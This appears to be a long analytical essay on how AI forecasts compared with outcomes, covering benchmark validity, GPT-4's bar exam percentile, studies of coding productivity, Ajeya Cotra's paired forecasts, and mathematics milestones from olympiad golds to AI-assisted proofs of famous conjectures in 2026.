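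The survey's starting figure partly explains the revenue error. The survey gave it as $4.7 billion, using OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the true figure for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents said they expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, which is still far too low because revenue grew about 4.8 times.

Respondents were also more overconfident about revenue than about the benchmarks. Some gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the actual result. These ranges contained it 70% to 87% of the time for the five benchmarks, but only 58% of the time for revenue.

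Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, made the same mistakes to a greater degree. She reports on Planned Obsolescence that she overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark and underestimated revenue, which she forecast at about $17 billion. She calls this the reverse of the conventional wisdom that people underestimate AI's test scores and overestimate its usefulness.

Public concern about AI grew much less than respondents expected, so not every practical result beat its forecast. Revenue shows that customers are paying for AI, but not necessarily that it does their work well, since they may be experimenting or buying because their competitors do. Still, easy tests alone would not explain why AI sales also grew faster than a group of enthusiasts expected.

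### Whether a score measures what its name promises

The 2025 survey's benchmarks show how loosely a test can match the work it represents. RE-Bench, for example, is meant to represent AI research. It has seven tasks, each scored so that the starter code gets 0 and a strong expert solution gets 1. The result of 1.13 therefore means that the AI did better than the expert solutions on average, but Epoch AI points out that the winning system attempted only five of the seven tasks. The tasks are also unusually tidy, with quick feedback and little going on at once, so a high score doesn't show that AI could run a real AI laboratory, which has many simultaneous projects and millions of lines of code.

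OSWorld has a different problem because the test changed after people had forecast scores on it. Its makers revised most of the tasks in July 2025 and about a tenth of the instructions after that, and another tenth of the tasks depend on live web pages. The result on this partly new test was 12.6 points above the median forecast.

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) looked for such problems in 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. The 29 reviewers found that fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Of the papers, 53% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models.

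The choice of questions can also limit what a score predicts. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that reuses questions from a competition that bans calculators. The organisers chose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a high score wouldn't show that a model can handle the awkward numbers of real problems.

Bean and colleagues also examined GSM8K, a popular benchmark of arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren, in detail. Its makers described it as useful for studying how language models reason. Bean and colleagues think it is a generally valid test of school mathematics, but they have two reservations. Models did noticeably worse on a fresh set of similar problems, which suggests that some had seen the originals in training. GSM8K scores also support claims about school mathematics much better than claims about logical reasoning in general. Both reservations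 matter if a forecaster used the score to forecast reasoning, but not if the forecast was only about the score.

A flawed benchmark can understate an AI's ability as well as overstate it. About a fifth of the benchmarks required answers in a particular format, and most gave at least some credit only for an exact match, so a model could lose credit for a correct answer in the wrong form. Low validity is a reason to distrust the inference from an early score, but it doesn't by itself show that the real ability must come later.

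One person judged most of the benchmarks in the review, and when two people judged the same one, they agreed only moderately. The review also left out tests that companies release without presenting them at a conference.

### GPT-4's bar exam

Only a third of the benchmark papers compared AI with people. These comparisons make a score sound like a milestone, but the result depends heavily on the comparison group, as an older case shows. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam, the test American lawyers take to qualify, with a score around the top 10% of test-takers.

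OpenAI didn't explain where the percentile came from. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, traced the likeliest source to a chart of results from Illinois. That chart covered the February exam, and most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July. In February 2021, for example, 426 of the 710 candidates in Illinois were repeating it. Martínez then estimated GPT-4's percentile against other groups:

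| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone taking the exam in July | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| People taking it for the first time | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th to 48th | 69th | 15th |

Every row uses the same GPT-4 score, 298 out of 400, but compares it with a different group of people. The percentiles are approximate because Martínez had to assume that human scores follow a bell curve. He reproduced the multiple-choice score but had doubts about how the essays were graded, so the essay percentiles could be further off.

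Doubts about GPT-4's percentile don't affect a forecast that AI would *pass* the bar exam. A forecast that AI would reach the top 10% has to specify which group of test-takers it means. If the forecast was that AI would do a lawyer's job, even a perfect percentile would have been weak evidence that it had come true. The exam covers general principles instead of the law of any particular state, and Martínez notes that lawyers don't answer multiple-choice questions for a living. The essays are probably closer to legal work, and GPT-4 did worst on them.

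This is weak evidence about AI in late 2026, which is far ahead of GPT-4. But the top-10% claim was among the most widely repeated signs of early progress in 2023, and a strict reader had good reason to give it less weight without raising the standard.

### What programmers produced

Software is the best field for comparing benchmark scores with actual work, because AI has done well on programming benchmarks, many programmers use AI, and their tools record what they do.

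In June 2025 a software company's chief technology officer told its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. The company measured output by the number of merged pull requests (batches of code changes accepted into its products) per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, slightly more than double.

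It is less certain how much of this increase came from AI. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and used other developers' output in the same month to account for changes that affected everyone. They estimated that AI multiplied output by about 1.46. The rest of the increase reached the whole company at once, and they can't tell how much of it was due to AI. Developers also chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Heavy users' output roughly tripled and light users gained nothing, but productive people may simply use AI more.

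A count of pull requests is only a stand-in for useful work, and a particularly risky one once a manager has made it a target. Engineers could have split the same work into smaller pieces. He and colleagues found instead that the typical pull request had grown from 35 lines to 61, and that more of them added features or fixed bugs. The share that the company later reversed didn't rise. They accept that none of this measures what the added code was worth.

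The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68% as automated reviewers took over much of the job. A steady rate of reversals is reassuring, but it doesn't include flaws that nobody has noticed yet.

The company's bills also show that revenue is an imperfect measure of usefulness. Between July 2025 and April 2026, its monthly spending on one AI coding tool rose about 20-fold, from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. The AI company's revenue from this customer therefore grew much faster than the customer's output.

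In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured the effect of AI tools from writing code through to releasing software. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched each one who adopted AI with a similar developer from a year earlier. Using all the generations of AI tools together raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 180%, the number of projects developers worked on by 50%, and the number of finished releases by only 30%.

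The gains shrink most between writing code and releasing software for agents that work alongside a programmer. These agents raised lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%. The 30% total leaves out any effect of agents that work on their own. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers didn't calculate that effect because such agents can't release software directly.

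Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by the work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and deciding when a product is ready. In their model, each stage combines what arrives from the stage before with new human effort, and neither can easily replace the other. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, on a scale where 0 means that one input can't replace the other at all. If the two inputs matter equally to begin with and human effort stays fixed, the output of a single stage grows by

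(½ × g⁻³ + ½)^(−1/3)

where *g* is the growth in the code arriving. The exponent −3 follows from the elasticity, as (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25. If twice as much code arrives, output grows 1.21 times. If an unlimited amount arrives, output grows only 1.26 times. The equal weights are chosen for illustration, but any weights would produce a ceiling.

A small rise in releases is therefore compatible with AI that writes code extremely well. Whether it counts against an early programming milestone depends on what the forecaster meant. If the forecaster meant that AI can write the code for a described change, the milestone was met, even if slow human review delays releases. The case for counting it as met is weaker if the forecaster meant that AI can do a software engineer's job, because that job includes the stages that still need people.

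The number of new apps rose in most of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any marketplace. A growing share of new apps had hardly any users. The extra apps may be poor, or people may take a while to find good ones, and the data can't separate these explanations. The study also leaves out software that companies build for themselves, where AI might help most.

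Both studies offer some evidence on whether higher benchmark scores lead to more work, though neither tested this directly. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 looked like large advances in programming when Anthropic released them in November 2025 and February 2026. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI users' lead over non-users didn't clearly grow after either release. But by then hardly anyone was working without AI, so the study could easily have missed a real effect. Demirer and colleagues, who had a far larger sample, found that the effects of AI tools did follow the timing of major model launches. Their result is the better evidence, and it suggests that the improvements extended beyond tests.

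### Cotra's paired forecasts

The modest and ambitious predictions about AI-made games, described earlier, belong to a set that Cotra published in January 2026, with one pair for each of five kinds of task. In each pair, she gave AI about an 80% chance of managing the easier task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of managing the harder one. On August 13 she scored them with the help of two AI models. Leaving out mathematics, Planned Obsolescence gives these verdicts:

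| Kind of task | Easier version | Verdict | Harder version | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Met | Win at *Slay the Spire 2* about as often as a top player | Not met |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Clearly not met |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video with two characters | Close | Make a film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | Not yet |
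| Game design | Make a two-hour visual novel as good as the worst ones on sale | Probably met | Make a ten-hour text adventure as good as a named classic | Not met |

With more than four months left, she thought games were slightly ahead of her forecasts, and logistics and video roughly on schedule.

Cotra's pairs of tasks are useful because the easier and harder versions are far apart. If any AI that can do the harder task can also do the easier one, her probabilities imply a 60% chance that AI would end the year able to do only the easier one. AI was in that position on games in August, when it had succeeded at Pokémon but not at the harder game. Cotra had already written down the harder game, so nobody can fairly present success at Pokémon as the stronger ability, and critics can't say she invented the harder game after seeing the result.

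The video pair worked less well. Cotra decided in August that she had made the two versions too close in difficulty, because making four coherent minutes may be the hardest part of making a ten-minute film.

Writing conditions down also didn't remove the need for judgement. Anthropic's Fable finished a Pokémon game in June after about 50 hours, which Cotra thought was close to what a ten-year-old would need. She then argued that the fairest comparison is how much computing each uses, and that the AI does much better than a child's brain by this measure. In January she had mentioned computing only as a budget, which she imagined as roughly what a person would charge for the same task. She explained in August that games interest her mainly as a way to see how well an AI learns while playing. Her January conditions ruled out special training for the game, which hints at this interest, but the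 explanation would have been more useful then.

The wording of the *Slay the Spire 2* forecast also differs between the two posts. In January the standard was a top player, and in August it was a top player with 50 hours of practice, which is presumably easier to match. The change did not affect the verdict. In the attempts Cotra found, AI agents with software built for the game won six of ten runs at the basic difficulty and none of 21 runs two levels higher.

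The birthday party is the oddest case, because AI seems able to do every part of it. The two AI models helping Cotra gave different answers on whether somebody had probably done it already without publishing it. She suspects that an AI could manage the whole party if someone put more effort and money into it than a birthday party would normally justify. She is much more confident that AI can't yet organise a wedding. Couples would pay for an AI that could, so she expects she would have heard of one, and she thinks AI's lapses in reliability and judgement would cause real trouble in a project of that size.

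Cotra admits that her milestones are biased towards tasks that are easy to specify, and therefore easier for AI. Pairing doesn't correct this bias, because the harder task also has to fit into a sentence or two. Even the wedding task includes a guest list, a budget and a date. The app developers in Demirer and colleagues' study first had to decide what was worth making, and a forecaster would find it much harder to write a test for that.

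## Mathematics from contest problems to research

One milestone in the 2016 expert survey required AI to both choose theorems worth proving and prove them, as mathematicians do. An easier one was to match the best entrants in a student contest. The organisers defined both milestones years before AI could meet either, so mathematics is a good field for measuring how long a stronger ability takes to follow a weaker one.

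### Forecasts of an olympiad gold

In a November 2021 exchange, Eliezer Yudkowsky gave AI more than a 16% chance of an olympiad gold by the end of 2025, and Paul Christiano gave it 8%. Yudkowsky also objected in that exchange to the Grand Challenge's open-source condition.

Christiano also gave AI a 4% chance of solving the contest's hardest problem. The last of the olympiad's six problems is usually the hardest, but he expected some kinds of problem, especially geometry, to be much easier for programs than for people. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* therefore counts problem 6 as the hardest unless it is geometry, or it is algebra and problem 3 is combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging things). In those two cases, problem 3 counts as the hardest.

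He then wrote that a gold would raise his probability of "transformative" AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, doubling the odds from 1:3 to 2:3. Transformative AI here means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. A gold without the hardest problem would raise his probability by less, and a silver or bronze wouldn't change it. Few forecasters have stated so exactly, before the event, how much a milestone would change their forecasts.

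One commenter, who had been on the jury of a harder contest, warned that AI might win gold with much less ability than a human medallist. The 2015 olympiad had two geometry problems, and several others that a specialised program might solve mechanically. He thought such a program could score 35 points while being nowhere near solving that year's sixth problem, which was combinatorics. Christiano replied that AI would get four attempts by 2025, that one of those contests would probably be easy for machines, and that this possibility accounted for most of his 8% forecast.

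According to the Forecasting Research Institute, experts in the 2022 tournament gave AI an 8.6% chance of winning the gold medal it later won, and superforecasters gave it 2.3%. The experts were about as doubtful as Christiano.

### Five problems out of six

In July 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) announced that its system had solved five of the six International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems perfectly, and OpenAI announced the same score. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* notes that this score, 35 points, was exactly the threshold for gold. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports that 67 of the 630 human contestants also won gold. Five of them had perfect scores.

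Both systems missed problem 6, which was combinatorics and therefore the hardest by Christiano's rule. He conceded the gold, but AI had not solved the hardest problem by his deadline. The commenter's warning came partly true, because AI scored 35 points without solving the combinatorics problem. However, the commenter had been thinking of specialised solvers, and these systems were language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary English.

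Christiano's rule made a difference in 2024, when an earlier Google system solved four problems and reached a silver-medal score. The system solved problem 6, which only five contestants solved, but missed problem 3. Because problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, problem 3 counted as the hardest under the rule. Without a rule written in advance, somebody could have argued that AI solved the "hardest problem" a year before it won a gold. The system also needed two to three days of computation instead of the contest's 4.5 hours per session, according to Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition*.

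### Whether the gold showed anything new

Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medals revealed little because of an unlucky set of problems. Evan Chen, who coaches the US team, rates the difficulty of olympiad problems on a scale where 5 is easy by olympiad standards and 50 is "brutal". He rated the five problems that AI solved at 5, 15, 15, 20 and 25, and the sixth at 50. Only one other olympiad since 2000 had as many problems rated 25 or below.

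AI had already solved harder problems. Google's system had solved a problem rated 30 from the American olympiad in May 2025, and the 2024 system had solved one rated 40. The 2025 contest had no problems rated between 25 and 50, so it couldn't test AI in that range. Epoch AI credits the two systems mainly with reliability, since each could submit only one solution per problem and produced five proofs without a logical gap.

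The mathematician Terence Tao also questioned the test conditions in a series of posts that month. He asked readers to imagine a national team that gets several days to work on the problems instead of a few hours. Its six members can work together, its leader can rephrase the questions and give hints, and the team submits only its best attempt. Students who would normally miss a bronze medal might then win gold. Tao said he wouldn't comment on results that AI companies reported themselves without disclosing their methods in advance.

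In tests on the same problems by the site MathArena, the best publicly available model solved the problem rated 25 in one of four runs. In each run, the model wrote 32 solutions and compared them with one another to pick the best, so this result took up to 128 attempts, whereas a contestant submits one solution.

Tao's concern applies more to OpenAI than to Google. Axios reports that OpenAI didn't enter the contest and tested its model on the problems itself, so it could have stayed silent after a poor result. OpenAI said that the model worked in two 4.5-hour sessions without the internet or other tools. The olympiad's coordinators marked Google's solutions by the same criteria as the students'. Neither company disclosed how much computing it used, but Christiano and Yudkowsky's terms limited only the time.

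Epoch AI's point is about what people learned in July 2025, and it doesn't make the milestone less early. If AI could already solve such problems that May, the ability arrived even further ahead of what the 2021 and 2022 forecasters expected. Even with an easy set of problems, the gold is still a fair test of Christiano's forecast, because he had included that possibility in his 8%. But an easy set is a good reason to infer less from the gold about AI's general ability, as he had said he would if AI missed the hardest problem.

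### Perfect scores a year later

At the 2026 olympiad in Shanghai, AI solved the hardest problems too. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that a model from the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu (RedNote in English) scored 42 out of 42. Huawei's system also got full marks, according to ABC Color's *IA alcanza puntaje perfecto en Olimpiada Internacional de Matemáticas* (2026).

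The conditions were stricter than those Tao had worried about. InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026) says that companies received the problems only after the students had sat the exam, and that the companies had to return solutions by a deadline. Xiaohongshu said that the rules forbade human intervention and that the organisers marked the solutions. The contest wasn't obviously easier than the year before. Seven of 666 students (1.1%) had perfect scores, compared with 0.8% in 2025.

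The American investor Deedy Das then gave the problems to four other models, including one each from OpenAI and Anthropic, and reported that all four scored 42. His informal test is weaker evidence than official marking, but it suggests that the ability was already common among the best models.

A perfect score includes the hardest problem, however one defines "hardest". AI therefore met Christiano's stricter milestone one contest after his deadline and a year after the looser milestone.

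### From contests to open problems

Contest writers design problems with known solutions that a talented teenager can find in a few hours. Research mathematicians work on problems that nobody has solved and that may take new methods. Test conditions matter more in contests than in research, because a contest score compares a machine with people under certain rules, and changing the rules changes what the score means. A correct proof of an open problem is new whether it took three hours or three years, though the conditions still affect how much credit the machine deserves.

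In May 2026, ten months after the golds, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes this as the first time a language model had resolved even a somewhat famous problem.

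By July, Anthropic's model Fable had helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra about when one can reverse a function built from polynomials. The counterexample shows that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force. The result is therefore harder to dismiss as the product of a fast search.

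In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a million-dollar prize. On October 6 the company released 722 papers on 372 open problems. They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that, under the usual assumptions, for many optimisation problems no fast algorithm can give even a slightly better approximation than the standard methods do.

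In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) quotes the first reactions of his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards proving the Unique Games Conjecture for as long as he had known her. She found the paper "so horribly written" that nobody could read it without AI help. She also said that the proof introduces "a completely new bizarre code", a recursive construction unlike the ones researchers had been using. Her second comment is evidence against the suspicion that the model had only combined known methods.

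Then, on November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, written as 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. The hypothesis, from 1859, states where a certain function equals zero, which determines how regularly the prime numbers are spaced.

Few AI milestones have been confirmed as clearly as this one. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the result the next day, so nobody needed to trust Alpöge or Claude to accept it. Volunteers used two independent tools to confirm that the theorem Alpöge had proved was exactly the version of the hypothesis already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. They then ran the proof through several checkers written by different people.

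### The Putnam milestone

The 2016 survey had two milestones in mathematics, and AI Impacts gives their exact wording. The easier one was to "perform as well as the best human entrants" in the Putnam competition, a yearly contest for North American university students. Its median forecast date was 2051.

In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the top human score was 90. On a loose reading of the milestone, AI reached it about 25 years early.

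The 2024 problems had been public for almost a year, and DeepSeek hadn't worked under contest conditions, so a strict reader could discount its result. But by July 2026 AI had earned an officially marked perfect score on new problems at an olympiad of comparable difficulty. The survey also asked only whether a top lab *could* do the task, so AI doesn't have to enter the Putnam officially. The task now seems clearly feasible, and even on the strict reading AI reached the milestone more than 24 years early.

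### The theorem milestone, word by word

The harder milestone, which had a median date of 2066, required AI to "routinely and autonomously prove mathematical theorems" publishable in top journals "today", "including generating the theorems to prove". Each of those conditions needs checking separately.

**Publishable.** The milestone is about theorems, and any top journal would have wanted the one in the Unique Games paper. A journal might well have returned the paper for rewriting, though, since Moshkovitz also found many of its citations irrelevant. The word "today" fixes the standard at what journals would have accepted in 2016, even if AI proofs become so common that journals turn most of them down.

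**Routinely.** OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), and published results on 372 of them, or about 9%. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI counted 63% of those as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. A complete Lean proof accompanied 42% of the results.

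A 9% success rate falls far short of "routinely" if the word means succeeding on most attempts. But these were major open problems, many of them much harder than those solved in a typical top-journal paper, and no mathematician solves one in eleven of those. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives the average computing per result as about three hours of its ChatGPT Pro service, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. If each failed attempt used as much computing as a successful one, a published result took about 32 hours of the service and cost $1,000 to $11,000. By November, solving open problems was routine by any ordinary standard. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that they were "dropping like flies" and that he could no longer write about each of them.

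According to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026), most of the October results each came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI published only ten of the prompts, so outsiders can't check whether the others contained useful hints, which would make those results less autonomous.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is much weaker evidence of autonomy. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a Quanta Magazine article that contrasts the October results with Alpöge's months of repeated, expert-guided work with Claude. According to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026), Alpöge says that he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.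 The proof is the most famous result of 2026, but it therefore fits the survey's wording less well than hundreds of less famous results do.

The requirement that AI generate the theorems it proves is the main reason to doubt that it has met the milestone. People had posed the unit distance, Unique Games and Riemann problems decades or more earlier, and OpenAI chose which 4,000 problems to give its model.

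AI does have to generate some statements in such work, because when a model can't prove a whole conjecture, it must find a special case that it can prove. The October release also has a 199-page proof that rules out zeros of Riemann's function in the outer quarter of the strip where they might have been. Mathematicians had long wanted a result of this kind, but the exact size of the excluded region presumably came from the model's argument. On a loose reading, this counts as generating a theorem.

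A strict reader would want AI to decide which questions are worth asking, as research mathematicians do. Nobody seems to have reported AI doing this regularly and getting results fit for top journals. It might already be feasible, since a lab could ask a model to propose theorems and prove them, though proposing theorems that other mathematicians will care about is harder than proposing true ones. Moshkovitz pictured a possible future that would be "heavenly" for people with vision and creative ideas, with AI checking and carrying out those ideas. Humans would still choose what to prove in that future.

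The organisers put this requirement in writing ten years before AI began proving theorems, so critics didn't invent it in response. It is also the part of the milestone that AI has not clearly met, so people who discount the milestones counted as early have a sound case here.

Even so, the choice of reading matters much less for judging the forecast than for judging what AI can do. On the loose reading, AI met the milestone in October 2026, about 40 years early. On the strict reading, AI hasn't met it, but the median forecast date is still 40 years away, so the forecast can turn out too optimistic only if AI takes longer than that. If AI starts choosing its own theorems in 2040, for example, it will be 26 years early.

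### The gap that forecasters expected

The survey's median forecasts for matching the best Putnam contestants and for routinely proving publishable theorems were 15 years apart. On the loose readings, AI reached these milestones 11 months apart, in November 2025 and October 2026.

The 15-year gap is the difference between the medians of two questions answered by different respondents, so few of them may have expected a gap that long. The gap also depends on how the answers are combined. For the Atari forecast, the choice of method shifted the date by almost nine years, but a shift that large would still leave the gap here several times longer than 11 months.

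Respondents may have assumed that AI would progress in mathematics the way people do. A student who does well in the Putnam normally needs years of further study before proving anything publishable, because most of the relevant mathematics is in papers the student hasn't read. A language model has been trained on much of that literature before it attempts a contest. Developers can also use similar training for both tasks, by having a model attempt many proofs and rewarding the correct ones. If respondents did make this assumption, the Putnam was a poor way to judge how far AI had come, because it made research look further away than it was.

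In mathematics, the early success was a step towards the harder goal, so Dreyfus's first-step fallacy doesn't apply. As Epoch AI argued, the olympiad gold of 2025 was a lesser achievement than doing research, but someone who ignored it for that reason would have had ten months' less warning of the first research results.

### What a Riemann proof was supposed to show

A proof can also meet a milestone without giving people what they wanted from it. In March 2026, eight months before Alpöge's announcement, Tao told an interviewer that mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they are fairly sure a proof will need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Almost all already believed the hypothesis was true, so the answer alone wasn't worth much.

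It is not yet clear whether Alpöge's proof meets that hope. According to Torres, written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, which sounds like at least a new combination of existing areas. But Williams writes that the proof is so long, broad and rough that nobody can yet say whether its ideas will be useful elsewhere. A mathematician who wanted understanding can therefore say the milestone is only partly met, and Tao's remark shows that this wish predates the proof.

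Yudkowsky reads much more into the result. Williams quotes him saying it was the mathematical result people had named in advance as "the obvious coal mine canary" for dangerously advanced AI. The best-known earlier text is Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which a hypothetical AI turns the solar system into computing hardware to work on the Riemann hypothesis. But Bostrom's story is about what a superintelligent machine might do with a harmless-sounding goal. It doesn't imply that any machine able to help prove the hypothesis is superintelligent, so it is poor evidence that forecasters had chosen this proof as a warning sign.

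### Recent forecasts were too slow as well

The 2016 respondents had little evidence to base their forecasts on, but people who had seen language models do advanced mathematics also underestimated progress. Benjamin Todd, for example, forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026, but AI had scored 94% by September.

After the Navier–Stokes result, superforecasters gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026, according to Williams. Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Neither milestone could count as early only because the test was weak, since mathematicians were already working on these problems, in the case of the Riemann hypothesis since 1859.

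One of Ajeya Cotra's paired forecasts of January 2026 was about AI writing a mathematics paper. When she scored her forecasts in August, she judged this one "beaten in spirit", going by the ability she had meant to track. People who discount early arrivals want forecasts scored this way, but here it counted in AI's favour. Someone who scores only what was written would want to check each of her conditions before agreeing. The October release, less than two months later, left much less doubt.

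### How long the stronger ability took

Lags in mathematics are probably shorter than in most other fields, because proofs can be checked and developers don't have to wait for customers, machinery or permits. Williams raises the possibility that AI can solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding, as Cotra found in August.

The lags also depend on the starting point. The lag to the first research result is 22 months instead of ten if it is counted from the 2024 silver medal. The dates below are for public announcements, so labs may have had each ability somewhat earlier.

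| Weaker version | Date | Stronger version | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad silver, after days of computing | July 2024 | Olympiad gold within the time limit | July 2025 | 12 months |
| Olympiad gold without the hardest problem | July 2025 | Perfect olympiad score | July 2026 | 12 months |
| Olympiad gold | July 2025 | A fairly famous open problem (unit distance) | May 2026 | 10 months |
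| Near-perfect score on a past Putnam paper | November 2025 | Publishable theorems in large numbers, mostly from single prompts | October 2026 | 11 months |
| One fairly famous open problem | May 2026 | The Riemann hypothesis, with expert guidance | November 2026 | 6 months |
| Proofs of theorems that people chose | October 2026 | Routine proofs of important theorems that AI chose | Not yet shown | At least 2 months |
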